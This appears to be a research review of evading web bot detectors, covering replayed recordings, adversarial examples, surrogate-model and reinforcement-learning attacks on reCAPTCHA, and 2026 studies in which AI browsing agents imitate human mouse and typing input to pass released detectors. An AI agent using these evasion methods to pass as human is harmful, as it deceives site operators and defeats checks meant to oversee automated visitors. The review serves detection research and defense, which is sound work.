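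The gap between copies and genuine repeats would probably be narrower on a large site, because a larger collection is more likely to contain two very similar sessions. A set of 2,000 sessions has about 2 million pairs, while a set of a million has about 500 billion, so even a tiny share of accidental matches could produce many false alarms.

Practice may narrow the gap further. Sadeghpour and Vlajic report that players generally became faster, and they show one player whose successive rounds grew more alike. But the evidence on speed is unclear, because they define a positive slope as an increase and then cite an average slope of +417 in the time per round as a sign that rounds got shorter.

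The original dataset contained no bots. An attacker also doesn't have to send exact copies. Sadeghpour later added random variation to the replay tool, which made it harder to detect to varying degrees. A threshold near zero catches exact replay, but raising it to catch altered copies also brings it closer to the values regular visitors produce.

### Recordings from another site

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), a study from Istanbul Technical University in the journal *IEEE Access*, compared defenses against several kinds of attack. The researchers collected data on two websites they had built and tested synthetic movements, as well as replays of recordings from the same site and from the other site.

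DTW worked well against replays from the same site. A random forest trained on labeled examples detected all the synthetic attacks and most of the replays from the other site. Unsupervised models, which learn without labels, did poorly on replays from the other site. This makes sense if they learned what human movement looks like, since the replays were recordings of human movement.

The random forest succeeded by using differences in task complexity between the two sites. It may therefore have learned to recognize movements from a different kind of page, which is useful but is weak evidence of whether a program sent them. An attacker who recorded people on a page similar to the target would remove much of that difference.

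A simple fixed rule about click patterns also worked against replays from the other site. For example, if a form takes three clicks to complete and the visitor makes seven, some on blank space, a rule can flag the visit without a model of hand movement. Adapting each movement to a button on the new page would probably defeat such a rule, because the clicks would follow the new page's layout. The researchers conclude that no single method is enough and recommend combining all three.

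### Adapted swipes on phones

Zhu and colleagues tested adapted recordings in their Agent Humanization Benchmark, which measures how closely AI agents that operate phone apps resemble people. They recorded people and agents in 21 apps and described each swipe with 24 features, including speed, acceleration, curvature and duration.

The agents' own swipes were nearly straight and easy to recognize. The researchers replaced them either with recordings they had rotated and scaled, or with B-splines, smooth curves similar to the Bézier curves described earlier. In the offline test, they edited swipes the agents had already made, while in the online test, the agents used the adapted recordings as they carried out tasks. The table gives the accuracy of an XGBoost classifier. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

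| Type of app | Agent's own swipes | B-spline, offline | Adapted recording, offline | Adapted recording, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 100% | 98.2% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Shopping | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Video streaming | 100% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Trip planning | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Office and learning | 100% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 100% |

The researchers highlight the social media result, where the classifier's accuracy was 94.5% against adapted recordings and 98.2% against B-splines. This was the largest advantage for adapted recordings in the five categories, and the methods tied in two of the others. The advantage disappeared in the online social media test, where the classifier got every swipe right. Adapted recordings had a clearer advantage against a support vector machine in four categories offline, but that classifier's accuracy was still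 about 90% or higher in all five.

Recordings can do better than curves, apparently because they supply human timing as well as a human path. In the offline social media test, swipe duration alone identified the agent's own swipes with 86% accuracy. A B-spline changed the path but had little effect on how long the swipe took, and accuracy stayed almost the same at 85%. An adapted recording reduced it to 55%.

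The features also help explain why human recordings didn't bring the classifiers' accuracy close to chance. An adapted swipe still started and ended where the agent had chosen, so the position and distance features were as accurate as before. Each was only about 62% to 66% accurate, but a classifier can combine them. Some of the remaining difference therefore lay in where the agent swiped, which a better recording cannot change. Scaling may also have distorted the acceleration, which remained the best single clue at 72%.

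The adapted swipes didn't consistently lower the agents' task success. Compared with unmodified agents, success rose in three categories and fell slightly in the other two.

Another experiment shows how repetition can expose a bot within one visit. The agents often paused for several seconds while their models chose the next action, and one system took 50 to 80 seconds. To hide the pauses, Zhu and colleagues had the software make small, harmless-looking movements. In the social media test, this lowered the accuracy of a rule based on pauses from 88% to 60%.

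But the software repeated the same fixed filler movements, which made the agent easier to identify. The accuracy of the best single swipe feature rose from 83% to 99.98%, and the support vector machine's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 99.6%. The extra movements also disrupted the tasks, because they sometimes changed the screen without the agent detecting it. In trip planning, the success rate fell from 71% to 15%.

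### Supplying recordings and remembering them

A bot that makes 20 movements per visit would use up a library of 10,000 recorded movements in 500 visits if it never repeated one. Each movement also needs roughly the right distance and direction, so the bot can't use just any recording. If the attacker sorts the library into 12 directions and 10 distances, each of the 120 groups contains an average of 83 recordings, and the groups the bot needs most often run out first. A larger library allows more visits and closer matches. Zhu and colleagues argue mathematically that adapted replay approaches human behavior as the library grows.

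Attackers can easily get recordings from published research datasets, but defenders can download the same datasets and add them to their archives. Private recordings are safer for attackers. Anyone who runs a busy website can collect them from visitors with an ordinary script, so replay costs less for attackers who already have an audience than for those who have to pay people to produce recordings.

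The defender has to keep records of earlier visits, which a classifier that scores each visit separately doesn't need. Storing them is the easier part, since a million 20-second sessions take up about 4 gigabytes. This assumes a point every 30 ms, or about 670 points per session, at 6 bytes per point.

Comparing them takes much more work. DTW needs a table of about 450,000 entries for two such sessions, so checking one new visit against a million old ones would require about 450 billion entries. A site would first need a quick way to rule out most of the archive, such as comparing only visits to the same page with similar click patterns.

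A site that stores past movements for longer can catch more reuse, but it has to keep detailed records of how real people behave. An attacker can also replay a recording that one site already has on file at another site, where it will be new unless the two sites share their archives.

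## How is input optimized against a particular classifier?

The generators and replays described so far produce input that resembles a person's. An attacker can instead optimize the input against one detector. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misclassify it, and it may look nothing like human movement. A GAN's generator is trained in a similar way, but against its own discriminator rather than a website's detector.

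Input can pass a detector without resembling human behavior. One classifier accepted Ghost Cursor's movements as human, while another detected them almost perfectly. Nilforushan and colleagues therefore measure acceptance by a detector and resemblance to human behavior separately.

### The smallest change that flips a verdict

Suppose a detector uses two features of a cursor movement: how straight the path is (x₁) and how even the speed is (x₂). Both are in standard deviations from the human average, so an average person is at (0, 0). The detector flags a movement as a bot's when this score is above zero:

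score = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10

A bot's movement at (2, 3) scores 6 + 12 − 10 = 8. The shortest path to the boundary changes the features in proportion to their weights, 3 and 4. Its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 8/√(3² + 4²) = 1.6 standard deviations. This reduces x₁ by 0.96 and x₂ by 1.28, which brings the score to zero, and the movement passes.

| Movement | Straightness (x₁) | Evenness of speed (x₂) | Score |
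|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Bot, unaltered | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Bot after the smallest sufficient change | 1.04 | 1.72 | 0 |
| Extremely crooked path at a very even speed | −10 | 5 | −20 |

To match the average person, the bot would have to change by 3.6 standard deviations, more than twice as much. The movement in the last row scores as more human than the average person does, even though no person moves like that. The detector adds up its evidence, so an extremely crooked path makes up for an unnaturally even speed. A second detector that looks for outliers would easily catch this movement.

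Small changes to the input lower the bot score more when the detector reads many numbers. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, changes every input value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. With the two features above, the score falls by 7ε, so ε has to be about 1.14. If a detector read 200 coordinates with an average weight of 3.5, the score would fall by 700ε, so an ε of about 0.011 would be enough.

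In a neural network, the effect of changing one input value depends on all the others, so the attacker calculates which way to change each value, takes a small step and repeats. This doesn't work directly on a random forest or XGBoost, because their scores change in jumps and a tiny change in the input usually has no effect. Against these models, the attacker has to use trial and error, or attack a different model and hope that the resulting input also fools the target.

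### From numbers back to mouse events

Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, where an attacker can alter any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Mouse and keyboard input has more constraints. If two events are 8 ms apart and the attack moves the second one 10 ms earlier, their order reverses. A shift of 0.3 pixels can disappear when the browser rounds the position. The mouse path also has to end on the button, and altered typing still has to produce the right text.

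Attacks on summary features can also produce combinations of values that no real movement could have. For example, if a detector uses path length, duration and mean speed, an attack can't raise only the mean speed and still describe a possible movement, because mean speed is path length divided by duration.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space of real objects, such as programs or documents. Computing an object's features is simple, but there is often no procedure for constructing an object with a desired set of features. The attacker therefore has to alter the object itself and check the resulting features. The alteration also changes some features the attacker did not mean to change, which the researchers call side-effect features.

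For example, a straight 600-pixel movement in 0.7 seconds has a mean speed of 857 pixels per second. To lower its path efficiency to 0.9, a program has to lengthen the path to 667 pixels, which raises the speed to 952 pixels per second if the duration stays the same. A detector that weights speed heavily might then give the bent path a more bot-like score than the straight one.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on such attacks. Their experiments use Android apps, but the constraints have clear counterparts in cursor movement.

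| Constraint | For a malicious app | For a cursor movement |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Adding code may be possible when removing it is not | A program can move points and change delays, but the browser decides when to report events |
| Preserved function | The app must still do its harmful work | The cursor must still reach and click the button |
| Plausibility | The app should look ordinary to an analyst | The movement should look ordinary to a person who inspects it |
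| Robustness to preprocessing | The change must survive the removal of unused code | The change must survive smoothing of the path |

Several earlier attacks on malware detectors fail one of these tests. One added permissions that the app never used, which a defender could strip out before classifying. Jitter in a cursor path may have the same weakness. A site that averages each point with its four nearest neighbors cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by more than half.

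Despite the constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they transplanted pieces of other software into malicious apps, which took a few minutes per app on average. They also argue that limits on the size of the change, which are standard in research on images, matter less for real objects. That seems right for bots too, since nobody has an original movement to compare the altered one with. But a movement to a button lasts less than a second, so it has much less room for additions than an app does.

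### Attacking a copy of the detector

An attacker who doesn't have the detector's weights has to calculate changes to the input on a surrogate model and hope that the real detector misclassifies the same inputs. In the standard version of this attack, the attacker sends inputs to the real detector and trains the surrogate on its classifications. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, tried the attack without any of the real detector's classifications.

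In their authentication experiment, the imagined attacker has infected someone's computer and recorded the owner's mouse movements, but cannot see or query the remote server that checks whether the owner is the one using the computer. The researchers built two authentication models, a linear support vector machine that used 64 features of the movement and a convolutional neural network that read a sequence of cursor velocities. They trained and attacked both models on two public datasets, Balabit (10 users) and TWOS (23 users). They gave half of each dataset to the server and half to the attacker, so the attacker's recordings were never part of the server's training data.

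The attacker tried these methods:

- **Statistics.** A program drew starting points and steps at random from the owner's recorded ones, and spaced them by the owner's median time gap.
- **Imitation.** A recurrent network learned to predict the owner's next cursor position from the previous ones, then generated whole movements.
- **A surrogate of a different design.** The attacker trained a network to separate the owner's movements from those in the other dataset. The attacker then used the fast gradient sign method to alter existing movements in a fixed number of steps, each meant to make the network more likely to accept them.
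- **A surrogate of the same design.** Here the attacker also knew what type of model the server used, and had data from the same group of users.

The table gives the share of forged movements that each authentication model accepted as the owner's. Ranges cover different versions of an attack. The last row gives the share of the owner's own movements that the model accepted.

| Input | Support vector machine, Balabit | Neural network, Balabit | Support vector machine, TWOS | Neural network, TWOS |
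|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Surrogate, different design | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Surrogate, same design | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| The owner's own movements | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |

In three of the four columns, the models accepted movements from the same-design surrogate more often than movements by the actual owner. Tan and colleagues explain that imitation can't be expected to do this, because a perfect imitator would pass exactly as often as the owner does. Their imitator came close against the neural network on Balabit, passing 69% of the time compared with the owner's 70%. An attack through a surrogate has no such limit because it optimizes for the movements the model accepts most readily, whether or not the owner ever moves that way. This is also a reason to be careful with Choudhary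 and colleagues' idea that replaying human movement is the theoretical ceiling for this kind of evasion. Replay limits how closely an attack can resemble human movement, but an optimized movement can score better than a real one.

Knowing the design of the model helped a great deal. Part of the gain could have come from the attacker's better data, but surrogates of the wrong design trained on that same data succeeded only 22% to 61% of the time. The mismatched surrogates in the third row had a further disadvantage because they had learned to tell one dataset from another, and may have picked up differences in recording equipment along with differences between people. The altered movements succeeded against the surrogates themselves 85% to 100% of the time, so most of the failures arose in the transfer to the real model.

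Tan and colleagues found that the statistical attack beat every version of the imitation attack against the support vector machine on Balabit, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that it consistently did worse than the neural attacks.

All the success rates come from weak authentication models, which rejected 30% to 48% of the owner's own movements. Their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, whereas an earlier design reached 0.96 on Balabit and 0.93 on TWOS. A website with such a high false-positive rate would drive visitors away, so the 92% success rate doesn't predict how often a bot would get past a real detector.

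The lesson about surrogates probably carries over to bot detection, where the attacker may even be in a better position. A surrogate for authentication has to be trained on recordings of one particular person, whereas a surrogate bot detector needs recordings of people in general, which anyone can download, and samples of bots, which the attacker can generate. The attacker still has to guess the detector's features and design. A deployed detector may also use evidence other than movement, which a surrogate trained on mouse recordings would miss. Tan and colleagues also scored the forged sequences directly. Sending them through a browser could have undone some of the small changes, because of rounding and event timing.

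Attackers who can't build a good surrogate may do better by replaying human input. *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* (López, Solano and colleagues, 2023) extends the work behind *SCRAP* to typing. It reports success rates of up to 87% for the mouse and 86% for the keyboard, and again finds that reused human input transfers between types of model better than adversarial examples do.

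### Using the score as a reward

An attacker who can see the real detector's scores doesn't need a surrogate. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually makes the rewarded actions more likely. If the detector's score is the reward, the agent learns to produce input that raises the score.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, works as follows. The agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. After a visit with total reward R, it adjusts its policy in the direction

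R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

where the sum covers all the actions in the visit. The gradient, ∇, points toward settings that make those actions more likely, so visits with high scores change the policy more than visits with low ones.

In a toy case, the agent chooses between two ways of approaching a button, A and B, each initially with a probability of 50%. The detector's human score is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The probability of A is a logistic function of one adjustable number, θ, which starts at 0. A visit with A raises θ by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a visit with B lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The average change is an increase of 0.15, which raises the probability of A from 50% to about 54%. The calculation uses no human recordings, so the agent would learn to favor A even if no person would move that way.

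A real visit includes hundreds of actions but yields one score, so the agent needs many visits to learn which actions help.

### Three attacks from 2019 to 2022

The best-known experiments of this kind targeted reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that rates each interaction from 0 to 1, where 1 means very likely legitimate, without showing a puzzle. Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019), in *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, treated the web page as a grid. At each step their agent could move the cursor up, down, left or right by a fixed distance, until it reached the button or ran out of steps. They counted a run as successful if it scored 0.9. On a grid of 100 by 100 positions, the agent succeeded in 97.4% of 1,000 runs. For larger screens, they divided the page into smaller grids and used the same agent on each. At 1,000 by 1,000, its success rate was 96.7%.

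It is unclear how many queries this took. Akrout and colleagues give a batch size of 2,000, which *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a later study of reCAPTCHA, treats as the total number of data points needed for training. But a batch is the data used in one update, and training normally takes many updates. It is also unclear where the training took place. Akrout and colleagues write that they trained the agent on a grid and then applied it to reCAPTCHA, so the agent may have learned to reach the button without seeing Google's scores.

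Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues (2022) gave their agents a wider range of actions in *Captcha me if you can*. Stanislowski describes the experiment in *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI*, a student paper from the University of Minnesota, Morris. The simplest agent moved the cursor in straight segments. Another could also follow curves and choose delays, and the most capable, called Abstract, could type and scroll as well.

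The researchers used three websites. They ran one themselves, and the owners of another, with hundreds of requests a day, let them see the scores. Abstract trained on this second site, where its average score rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. They then tested it on a larger site where they could observe only whether it blocked the agent. The results depended on how trustworthy the browser looked before the agent had done anything:

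| Browser's initial standing | Visits not blocked, bot without learning | Visits not blocked, Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| Poor | 20.8% | 70.1% |

Training took months of real interaction, according to Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) in *Broken Gates*. Stanislowski gives no total number of visits but explains that the work was slow because frequent or repetitive requests lower the reCAPTCHA score, so the agents couldn't visit often. When the researchers reported the problem, Google marked it as intended behavior that it would not fix.

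The third attack, described in *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used bots that learned to evade a detector based on web logs (the server's record of the pages a visitor requests) rather than mouse movement. According to Iliou's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Based Detection and Evasion Techniques for Advanced Web Bots*, the bots changed their browsing depending on whether the detector had caught them. This yes-or-no result carries less information per attempt than a score. When the researchers retrained the detector on the new behavior, the bots trained again and evaded it again.

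Google has had years to change reCAPTCHA since these experiments, so the success rates don't describe the current service.

### Did the agents learn to move like people?

Later papers often say that input optimized against a classifier resembles human behavior, but the evidence for this is thin. Ousat and colleagues write that Akrout's agent learned human-like mouse trajectories, and Stanislowski describes Abstract as mimicking human browsing habits.

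Akrout and colleagues' agent could hardly have moved like a person. It could not choose its speed or wait, so it could not learn when a hand accelerates or slows down. It also couldn't move diagonally. To reach a button 80 pixels away horizontally and 60 vertically, it had to travel at least 140 pixels instead of the straight-line 100, so its path efficiency was at most 0.71. A browser that merged several small steps into one event would hide part of this stepped path. If a detector gave such movement a score of 0.9, it either failed to recognize the movement as artificial or based the score on something else.

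The same paper provides good evidence for the latter. When the researchers opened the page with Selenium, the browser automation library, reCAPTCHA always returned a low score, even when a person was moving the mouse. Connections through the anonymity network Tor also scored low, and browsers with a connected Google account scored higher than those without. Akrout and colleagues then ran their experiment in an ordinary browser without an account. They didn't report how a simple straight-line movement would have scored there, so the 97.4% can't be credited to learning.

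Movement made some difference, since the agent's failure rate rose above 20% when it moved 10 pixels at a time. The researchers suspect that the jumps looked less human. That is plausible, but larger steps also produce fewer events, which might explain the increase too.

The 2022 experiment also tested a bot that didn't learn. With a browser in good standing, that bot passed 84.3% of the time, so learning accounts for about 15 percentage points of the learning bot's 99.6% pass rate. With a browser in poor standing, learning added 49 points. But having a browser in good rather than poor standing raised the pass rate of the bot that didn't learn by 63 points. Ousat and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, when the score in their tests varied with the state of the browser and its Google account.

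Learning helped Abstract score higher, but its movements may not have become more human. It could have learned to scroll more, wait longer or avoid one habit that the detector penalized. A direct test would compare its recorded movements with people's, using a classifier that played no part in the training. Another test would send a person's movements, the agent's and a plain script's through the same browser and account. If all three scored alike, the movement would not explain the agent's success.

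### Defenses and their limits

Adversarial training adds attack samples, labeled as bots, to the detector's training data. According to *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics*, *SCRAP* found that this worked well against its own replay attack. Such results may not hold against attackers who adapt, as the web-log bots did to a retrained detector. Almost any defense will look good in a test where the attacker doesn't respond to it.

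Retraining can also lose the site some of its human visitors. Suppose people's features in the toy detector are independent and normally distributed. Human scores then average −10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of people. If the constant changed from −10 to −5, the bot would have to alter its movement by 2.6 standard deviations instead of 1.6, but the false-positive rate would rise to 16%. A detector with more features may exclude the attack with a smaller increase in false positives, which is the hope behind retraining.

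In their work on detecting networks of infected computers, Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues (2022) point out that synthetic attack samples may not keep the meaning of the original inputs (*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Botnet Detection*). For mouse input, this would mean training a detector on movements that miss the button or run backward in time, so it would learn to reject attacks that nobody can carry out.

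A site can also reveal less. Google (2018) announced that reCAPTCHA v3 would give the score to the website, which would set its own threshold and decide what to do, so a visitor may see only whether the site lets them through. The scores are also coarse. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists 11 levels, of which only 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 are available until the site's owner adds a billing account. Google presents this as a condition of the service rather than a defense, but it hides small improvements from an agent trying to learn.

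Stanislowski adds that the score probably contains deliberate random noise. Noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a new way of moving raises the true score by 0.02, the agent needs about 800 visits with each version before the difference reaches two standard errors.

Hiding the score on one site does little if the attacker can learn elsewhere. Abstract passed 99.6% of the time on a site where it received no scores, because it had trained on another site that used the same service. The surrogates of Tan and colleagues needed no verdicts at all. Hiding scores also limits defenders, since a shop that receives only "pass" or "fail" can't set a stricter threshold for a large purchase than for a search.

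Limits on queries have similar strengths and weaknesses. They seem to have made the 2022 attack take several months, which would deter many attackers. But a limit applies only to queries that the site can link to the same visitor. If an attack needs 50,000 verdicts and the site allows 100 a day per visitor, one machine needs 500 days, but 100 machines need only five if the site can't connect them. Limits also have no effect on an attacker who trains a surrogate offline.

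Another approach is to use several detectors that make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest switching between models at random and tracking how often each one raises an alarm. On Balabit, the support vector machine flagged 8% of the movements optimized against a surrogate of the same design, while the neural network flagged 66% of them. The two models flagged 41% and 30% of the owner's movements, respectively. Over 20 movements per model, the attacker would trigger about 2 alarms from the support vector machine and 13 from the neural network, while the owner would trigger about 8 and 6, so the two are easy to tell apart.

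On TWOS the gap was smaller. The two models' alarm rates were 38% and 80% for the attacker, and 30% and 48% for the owner. The researchers also rotated the owner's movements by 45 to 90 degrees to test ordinary changes in the data. The two rates stayed within 10 percentage points of each other on both datasets, so a large gap pointed to an attack. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the switching and optimized against both models at once.

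Detectors differ more when they use different evidence. Another study by Iliou and colleagues found that combining web logs with mouse movements was more effective and more robust against advanced bots than using either alone. To evade a combined detector, an attacker has to imitate both the order in which a person visits pages and the path of the cursor. Several models that use the same mouse events offer less protection, especially against replay.

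## Are AI agents that generate human-like input still detectable?

Most AI browsing agents don't try to move the mouse or type like people, and classifiers recognize them almost every time. Agents that imitate people have evaded detectors that researchers released in 2026. A newly trained classifier still found differences between one such agent and people, mainly in the time between actions, but the comparison included only six people.

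### Agents that don't imitate people

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published recordings of seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a website the researchers had built, where it booked a flight, shopped for keyboards or summarized a forum thread in a reply. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 records.

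The researchers trained XGBoost classifiers to sort the visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of visits assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's visits that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's average F1 across the classes was 0.999 with the behavioral features, but only 0.82 with 418 features of the browser fingerprint, which consists of properties such as screen size and installed fonts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

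The gap between those scores is little evidence of how well each method separates agents from people. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome sometimes had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier confused them with one another. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that a human visitor and an agent could share one on a real site.

The behavioral differences were large. The table gives the average time from releasing one key to pressing the next, and the average hold time.

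| Visitor | How it entered text | Gap between keys (ms) | Hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Mostly by typing | 120 | 97 |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 | 53 |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 | 10 |
| Skyvern | Typing the last 20 characters, inserting the rest directly | 9.5 | 11 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or typing when told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with Ctrl+V | – | 67 |
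| Comet | Pasting, after Ctrl+A on Windows | – | 3 |
| Atlas | Pasting without keys | – | – |

At these rates, a student takes about 22 seconds to type 100 characters and Browser Use takes about 1.6. Browser Use's code specifies a gap of 18 ms and a hold of 1 ms. The page recorded different values, probably because the browser processed the events in bursts, so a program doesn't fully control the timing that a website records.

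Skyvern and Manus pressed Delete about as often as the students did, but for different reasons. Skyvern typed an answer, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, while Manus pressed Delete before it started filling in a field. This difference shows up in the order of the keys but not in a count of corrections.

Skyvern, Manus and Browser Use also scrolled in jumps, often moving to the same position on the page in 0 ms, presumably because they had worked out where to go from the page's code. Other agents scrolled in several short jumps, as if looking at each view in turn. ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than the students on average, so more scrolling doesn't always indicate a human.

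The most important behavioral feature was whether the visit included a paste event. This feature works for these agents, but people also paste addresses and order numbers, so a site that flagged every visit with a paste would have many false alarms. The second most important feature was the range of angles in the cursor's path, since the agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets.

The classifier performed worse on unfamiliar tasks. When trained on two tasks and tested on the third, it had an F1 of 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding the browser features brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The eight-way score doesn't separate errors involving people from mix-ups between agents, which would matter less to a site that only needs to detect whether a visitor is human.

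A site may also want to act before the visit ends. Wang and colleagues repeated the test using only the first 5 seconds of each visit, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The behavioral score stopped improving after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished their task. With browser features added, it leveled off after about one minute.

These findings may not stay true of a particular agent for long. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), another study of agents' ordinary behavior, describes Skyvern's mouse activity as human-like and reports that it entered text without any keydown events, but Wang and colleagues saw its pointer jump between targets and saw it type with keystrokes. The studies may have used different versions, settings or tasks.

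### Imitation delivered by automation software

In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues tested whether detectors still catch an agent when its movements become more human but its software stays the same. They recorded 1,025 ordinary sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. They then tested 1,274 sessions with imitated human input: 150 with rule-based curves and delays, 600 with GAN-generated movements and 524 with replayed human movements. Their detectors caught every session, although the agents in the training data had not tried to imitate humans.

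About 70% of the ordinary sessions had been in the training data, so the imitating sessions are the fairer test. The way Playwright delivers events made the agents detectable, regardless of how their movements looked. The number of mousemove events per second and the variation in click duration were enough to identify every agent without mislabeling any person or simulated bot in the test data as an agent.

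The researchers had expected to detect agents by their rhythm of pausing while the language model worked out the next step and then acting in a burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, but still detected every agent after removing all four. The pauses may still be informative, but they couldn't improve detection here because Playwright's artifacts already separated the agents perfectly.

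The human data came from CAPTCHA recordings, the bot sessions were simulated, and a single language model produced all the agent sessions. The CAPTCHA recordings may make the mousemove rate look more reliable than it is, because people solving a puzzle with the mouse move it almost constantly, while people reading an article may not touch it for a minute.

The main limitation is that every attack used Playwright, so the results don't cover input sent through the operating system or from a device that imitates a mouse.

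### Sessions that passed the released detectors

In November 2026, Nilforushan and colleagues tested an agent whose input reached the page through the browser's native path, the same one that a physical mouse and keyboard use. A language model chose the actions, and the mouse and typing generators described earlier carried them out. The researchers could switch each generator on or off.

They first ran Wang and colleagues' classifier, without further training, on 30 sessions per setup. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to "human".

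| Input | Ordinary Chromium | The researchers' browser |
|---|---|---|
| The software's default input | 8% | 0% |
| Generated typing only | 32% | 2% |
| HumanTyping, a rule-based typing tool | 11% | 9% |
| Generated mouse movement only | 100% | 98% |
| Ghost Cursor, a rule-based mouse tool | 100% | 100% |
| Generated mouse movement and typing | 100% | 100% |

The result depended almost entirely on whether the cursor moved. The agents in the classifier's training data had never moved it continuously, so any continuous movement counted as strong evidence of a human. Ghost Cursor did as well as the learned generator, so the 100% is evidence of gaps in the training data and provides very little evidence of how human-like the generated movement was.

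A detector with different features can catch some of these sessions. Nilforushan and colleagues trained a random forest on Wang and colleagues' recordings. It flagged all 24 sessions in which the agent used only one of the two generators, but none of the 12 in which the agent used both generators in the researchers' browser. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 155 records from people.

The second released system was AgentShield, which Ali and colleagues built to protect web forms from AI agents. One of its two forms is fixed, and the other reveals more fields depending on the visitor's answers. Nilforushan and colleagues ran AgentShield's detectors without retraining them and counted an agent's attempt as complete only if every submitted answer was correct. Each entry in the last two columns gives the average for the fixed form, then the average for the changing form.

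| Visitor | Sessions flagged | Cursor movements per session | Key hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 of 11 | 110 / 175 | 115 / 108 |
| Agents with their default behavior | 139 of 139 | 21 / 22 | – |
| The researchers' agent, default input | 10 of 10 | 5 / 4 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| CloakBrowser with "Humanize" | 0 of 10 | 278 / 190 | 30 / 25 |
| The researchers' agent, both generators | 0 of 10 | 178 / 162 | 121 / 128 |

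The drop from 139 of 139 to 0 of 10 is large, but again the learned generators weren't needed to pass. CloakBrowser passed even though its hold times were only about a quarter as long as people's. Nilforushan and colleagues attribute this to its many cursor movements, which AgentShield evidently weights heavily.

Ten sessions are also too few to rule out chance. A detector that catches a quarter of such sessions on average would still miss all ten about 6% of the time.

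### The pause before the click

Nilforushan and colleagues then trained new XGBoost classifiers to separate each kind of agent session from the 11 human ones. They used keyboard, mouse and pacing features separately and always tested on sessions left out of training. The table gives ROC-AUCs for whole sessions. Its last column gives the median pause between the cursor's final movement and the mouse button press, which was 58 ms for people.

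| Agent sessions | Keyboard | Mouse | Pacing | Pause before click (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with their default behavior | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.949 | 2.8 |
| CloakBrowser with "Humanize" | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.739 | 162.5 |
| The researchers' agent, both generators | 0.680 | 0.986 | 0.687 | 15.5 |
| The same agent with added pauses | 0.646 | 0.782 | 0.594 | 63.5 |

The mouse score of 0.986 in the third row is surprising, because the generated movements matched people's well. Speed alone gave an ROC-AUC of 0.500 and straightness 0.527, both close to guessing. The input was detectable because the browser pressed the button almost as soon as the generator had moved the cursor there, whereas people paused briefly first.

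The researchers fixed this by drawing pauses from the students' clicks in Wang and colleagues' data. They changed neither generator and used no timings from the people in the AgentShield test. The mouse score fell to 0.782, and AgentShield still flagged none of the ten sessions. The pauses had identified the agent almost perfectly, but they lost most of their usefulness for detection once the researchers noticed them and could copy human recordings.

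An ROC-AUC of 0.782 is better than guessing, but the test is small. Ten agent sessions and 11 human ones make 110 pairs, and the classifier ranked about 86 of them correctly on average. The keyboard score moved from 0.680 to 0.646 even though the typing generator stayed the same, so differences of that size are probably noise. In a comparison with scores from randomly shuffled labels, the mouse score was higher than chance would easily explain (p = 0.030), but the pacing score was not (p = 0.264). With so little data, the pacing result doesn't establish that the agent's pacing was human-like.

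The human data is the weakest part of the evidence. All 11 human sessions came from six AgentShield authors, who knew the forms and why they were filling them in. Visitors to a real site may use trackpads or screen magnifiers, have tremors, or stop halfway through to find a bank card. A detector fitted to six researchers could flag many of these visitors as bots.

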